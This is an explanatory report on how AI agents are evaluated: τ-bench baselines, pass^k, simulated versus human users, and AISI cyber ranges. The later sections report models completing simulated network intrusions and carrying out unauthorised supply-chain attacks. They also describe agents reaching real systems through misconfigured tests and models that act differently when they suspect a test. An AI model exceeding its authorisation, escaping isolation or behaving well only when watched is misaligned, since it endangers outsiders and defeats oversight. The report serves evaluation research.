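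An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. When a customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, for example, the correct final database is the unchanged one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. GPT-4o scored 35.2% on the airline tasks in the original study, so that score alone was no evidence of skill. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) counted five shop tasks, or about 4%, that an agent passes by doing nothing. It also confirmed that the scoring program rejects a run with one wrong database change or one wrong required answer. Testers can first run an agent that does nothing and report its score as a baseline. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since corrected many tasks after outside audits, according to its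 *𝜏³-Bench*.

A hospital needs an agent that succeeds every time, not just on average. Yao and colleagues therefore run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over the tasks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This estimates the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent completes a task in six of eight attempts, pass^1 is 75%, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%.

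GPT-4o had a pass^1 of 61.2% on the shop tasks and a pass^8 of just under 25%. If it had been equally likely to complete every task, pass^8 would have been 0.612⁸, or about 2%. So it must have completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely, which gives a developer reason to look for what the hard tasks have in common.

### How simulated users differ from people

Yao and colleagues used only simulated customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested what difference this makes in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The typical gap is smaller, because 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, but the agent still completed more tasks when most general-purpose models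 played the customers than when people did.

The simulated users were easier to serve. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0%. Simulated users also tended to give all the details at once and to complain less. But the agent did worse with four models trained specially to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role, not to greater realism, so a lower success rate does not prove that a simulated user is more lifelike.

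After each conversation, people said whether the agent had completed the task. They judged it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check and in about 67% of those that passed. If both figures use the same definition of success, the check didn't predict the customer's opinion. The check could still be right, because a customer who talks the agent into a forbidden refund may leave satisfied, and a patient may be delighted with a slot that should have gone to someone with a more urgent need. The hospital would need to measure both whether the agent booked correctly and whether patients were satisfied.

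Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked which people simulated users represent worst. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and each completed four shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The 18 tasks covered six levels of difficulty, from those that succeeded in none of five simulated runs to those that succeeded in all five. Their calibration error is

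Σ wᵢ · |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated)|

where sᵢ is the success rate at difficulty level i and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level.

| Participants | Age | Success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| US, Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
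| US, African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Simulated users were the poorest substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian participants. The difference in success between speakers of African American Vernacular English and Standard American English remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, but the differences between countries were too small to distinguish from chance. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences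 between the groups. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people.

The average success rate hides most of the calibration error because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The simulated success rate averages 50% over the six levels by design, and the American participants' rate was 45.2%, about 5 points lower, but their calibration error was 15.1 points. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had never succeeded with a simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

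Selection probably explains some of the gap on the hardest tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵), so some of the tasks with no successes failed all five runs by chance. Fresh simulated runs of the chosen tasks would have shown how many. Selection can't explain why some groups fared worse than others, because all the groups had the same tasks and the same simulated results.

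Failures also had different causes with simulated users than with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent in 48.9% of the simulated ones but only 24.5% of the human ones. People more often misunderstood the task or left something out. A developer who studied only simulated conversations would spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping confused customers.

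Simulated users can also exaggerate differences between people. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), people's success rate rose from 50.0% on their first attempt to 79.3% on their last, while simulated "novices" succeeded 25.0% of the time and simulated "experts" 100.0%. The simulated users also announced their next action in 23.8% of their utterances, while people did so in 1.3%.

### Checking the simulated user

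Simulated users don't always follow their instructions. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, kept GPT-5.5 as the agent in 375 tasks and changed only the model that played the user. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulated users. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated user broke at least one of its instructions.

The simulated users' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. This lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, but in successful conversations with this fault, the agent made an average of 1.06 fewer tool calls. For example, if a simulated patient opens with her name, date of birth and patient number, the hospital can't tell whether its agent would have checked her identity.

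In some tasks the simulated user also has tools, such as one for changing phone settings. One simulated user claimed to have turned off aeroplane mode without using the tool for it. *τ²-Bench* (2025), which introduced these telephone-support tasks, reported that simulated users were more reliable in them than in other tasks because the setting restricts what they can do. Jain and Sandhu found the reverse: all seven models followed their instructions least often in those tasks. The two studies used different models and criteria, so a hospital can't assume that restricting what a simulated patient can do will make it reliable.

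Jain and Sandhu's measure misses some faults. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and applied the criteria. A mechanical check found 54 conversations in which the user had skipped a required action, and 23 of these had passed every criterion.

A simulated user can follow its instructions and still react unlike a person. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared users' actual next messages in real chatbot conversations with simulated ones. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of replies that challenged their position and 8.2% of those that endorsed it. A simulated user based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each. Whether the chatbot seemed to be right affected the simulated user more than it affected real users. When a reply challenged its position, the simulated user pushed back on 21% of replies judged correct and 49% of those judged incorrect, compared with 19% and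 24% for real users.

This matters for the hospital's test of whether its model withdraws correct advice when a patient objects. Many objections from a simulated patient like this one would be to bad advice, which the model would be right to withdraw. The tester should therefore instruct the patient to object whether or not the advice is sound. Language models did all the labelling in Huang's study, and one of two alternative judges found almost no difference between Luna and real users. Two Claude models adjusted to challenges about as much as people did, but they pushed back far too often.

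A simulated user that passes for a person may still give an agent unfair feedback. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared real and simulated users of coding agents and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, close to chance. They judged whether the messages looked human, not whether the feedback was fair to the agent.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested measures of the quality of simulated users. They sabotaged a simulated user in ten ways, such as changing its goal, removing its requirements or telling it to approve broken work, and checked whether existing measures gave it a lower score. Three sets of measures, including one adapted from *SWE-Together*, each detected five or six of the ten faults. None detected a user that favoured one agent, although this changed the agents' ranking.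 Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own measures detected all ten, but the same team had designed the faults. In a comparison against 351 real sessions, none of six simulated users was best at both ranking agents and resembling the original users.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. If the hospital picks that smaller set at random, it can use the results to correct its estimate of the agent's success rate, just as human labels correct a judge model. If the agent scores 14 points lower with people than with simulated patients on those tasks, the hospital subtracts 14 points from the agent's overall success rate with simulated patients. The corrected rate applies only to patients like the people who took part.

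### A simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company network with four subnets and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder. The agent starts inside the network without passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and copy data from a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, so evaluators can see how far the agent got even when an attempt fails.

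Testing one skill at a time can't show whether a model can combine dozens of steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the cyber range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

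Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, and three successes with a rate from 7% to 65%, so the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be chance. The results do show that both versions can complete the attack, since one genuine success is enough to establish that. Failures are harder to interpret. The first version failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which is about industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure was little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment. The newer version completed that range in three of ten attempts.

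The ranges have no active defenders, lack common defensive tools and don't penalise an agent for setting off alarms. These omissions could greatly inflate success rates. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stopped the attack, only about 19% (0.95³²) of otherwise successful attacks would get through, and a success rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. Real defenders might be much better or worse. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network, and plans ranges with active defences.

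A simulated network can also show whether an agent goes beyond its instructions, which a count of completed steps does not measure. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Supply-chain attacks reach a target through software it relies on.

### Keeping the test separate from the world

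According to developers' disclosures, misconfigured tests let agents reach the systems of real organisations in 2026. AISI also had an incident. Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test* reports that AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems in July. AISI sometimes gives agents internet access and turns off some safety filters to see what they can do. In its account, AISI calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

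Testers therefore have to verify that a test is isolated, because a setting labelled "offline" does not guarantee that the network is cut off. Before each series of tests, someone should try to reach outside systems from inside the agent's environment, using the agent's permissions and every route it might use, including web requests, software downloads and email. A separate system should record outgoing traffic and stop the test if anything unexpected appears. The hospital should make sure that the simulated booking system contains no working passwords for the real one and no real patients' telephone numbers.

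Isolating an agent during a test protects outsiders and also makes the results more reliable, because an agent that finds the answer on the internet has not shown that it could work it out. But strict isolation can make a test less realistic, because an agent that can't download ordinary software may conclude that it is being tested.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its stated belief, that it is in a test. It threatens validity if the model then behaves differently from how it behaves in use. Let r be the share of conversations that the model takes for tests, b₁ its failure rate in those conversations and b₀ its failure rate in the rest. Its overall failure rate is

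r · b₁ + (1 − r) · b₀

Suppose the hospital's model gives way to an objecting patient 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 80% of test conversations and 5% of real ones, its failure rate will be 3.6% in testing but 9.6% in use. If the model failed equally often whether or not it suspected a test (b₁ = b₀), recognising tests would not distort the measured failure rate. A tester therefore needs to know separately whether the model recognises tests, whether it says so and whether it behaves differently as a result.

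Models' test conversations are easy to tell from their real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with several kinds of traditional test. A detector asked directly whether each conversation was an evaluation classified 98.9–100% of the test conversations in every category as evaluations, but only 5.38% of the real ones. These results are evidence that the tests contain many clues, but they don't show how GPT-5.2 reacted to them. Unlike the detector, a model in ordinary use is not asked whether a conversation is an evaluation.

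Statements of suspicion are easier to collect. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) scans each transcript and records whether the model said it was being tested, was unsure, or gave no sign of suspicion. In the GPT-5.2 study, traditional alignment tests, which look for undesirable behaviour, produced signs of awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often as real conversations did. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If later versions mention tests less often, the tests may have become more realistic, or the models may have stopped commenting on them.

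To find out whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, the tester has to vary the clues that suggest a test and keep the task the same. Comparing the conversations in which a model voices suspicion with the others isn't enough, because an implausible situation could cause both the suspicion and the unusual behaviour. The evidence that models recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence that this changes their behaviour. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites earlier work showing that leading models often recognise tests, but says only that they "may" behave differently when they believe someone is observing them.

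A test can still be informative when the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes clues in the task from clues in the environment. A patient who asks a hospital's agent to delete another patient's booking might make the agent suspicious in real use too, so its behaviour in the test could still be a fair guide. A calendar in which every patient is called John Smith is a clue found only in the test. To isolate clues in the environment, a tester can recreate an ordinary real conversation inside the test environment. If the model is more suspicious of the copy than of the original, the environment is causing the extra suspicion.

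### Making tests more realistic

The remedy that takes the fewest resources is a realism filter, like the one in Petri 2.0. A judge model scores each of the auditor's messages and tool results, and the auditor must revise any that score too low. This can remove obvious mistakes, such as a patient who writes like a textbook, but the tested model may notice oddities that the judge misses. The filter also checks one step at a time, so it may accept messages that are plausible individually but don't make sense as a whole. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* treats the filter as a baseline for other methods to improve on.

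Testers can also give the agent the same instructions and tools it has in real use, or rebuild the situation from a real conversation. AISI's case study uses records of AISI staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These records supply details that a generator might not produce, such as half-finished files and abrupt requests, but they may poorly represent how people in other jobs use the agent.

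Testers can also replay part of a real conversation and let the tested model continue it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* provides the best evidence on this method. On three measures of awareness, including the detector's verdicts, the rates in replayed conversations were at most 2.6 times those in real ones. The detector's rate was at most about 14%, compared with nearly 100% for traditional tests. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. A new model has to continue another model's replies and might notice that they don't sound like its own.

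Replays contain only situations that have already occurred, so dangerous ones will be rare. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* describes a method called LURE, which replays a real session and adds a test request at the end. Continuation audits also continue from a real session. In both methods, the added part is the most likely place for a clue that the session is a test.

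*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* measures how much less realistic a real session becomes when an audit continues it. A judge model compares an audit with a real session and picks the more realistic one. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which it picks the audit, so 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart. The judge also compares the original session with other real sessions. If the original wins 48% of the time and its continuation 35%, the audit has lowered the win rate by 13 percentage points. Ten of the 30 real sessions used for comparison contain misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't identify the audits. The 90 audits continue only ten original sessions, so the win rate is less precise than it would be with 90 independent audits.

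All these methods except the filter can require private data. Patients' messages describe illnesses, families and jobs, and a rare diagnosis with an age and a town may identify someone even without a name. Removing those details can change how urgent a message is, and a placeholder such as "[NAME]" is a clue that the conversation is a test. The hospital could instead change the details consistently, but a clinician would then have to check that the correct answer is still the same.

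Another option is to ask for consent, as in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), where people who use coding agents choose which of their recorded sessions the researchers may turn into a simulated version of themselves. The researchers delete the chats and the simulated user once the replays are ready, and keep only the participants' ratings and comments. Deleting them protects the participants, but nobody can later run the same simulated user with a new agent. The developer usually holds the real conversations, so outside evaluators have to ask for access, recruit volunteers or, like AISI, record their own staff.
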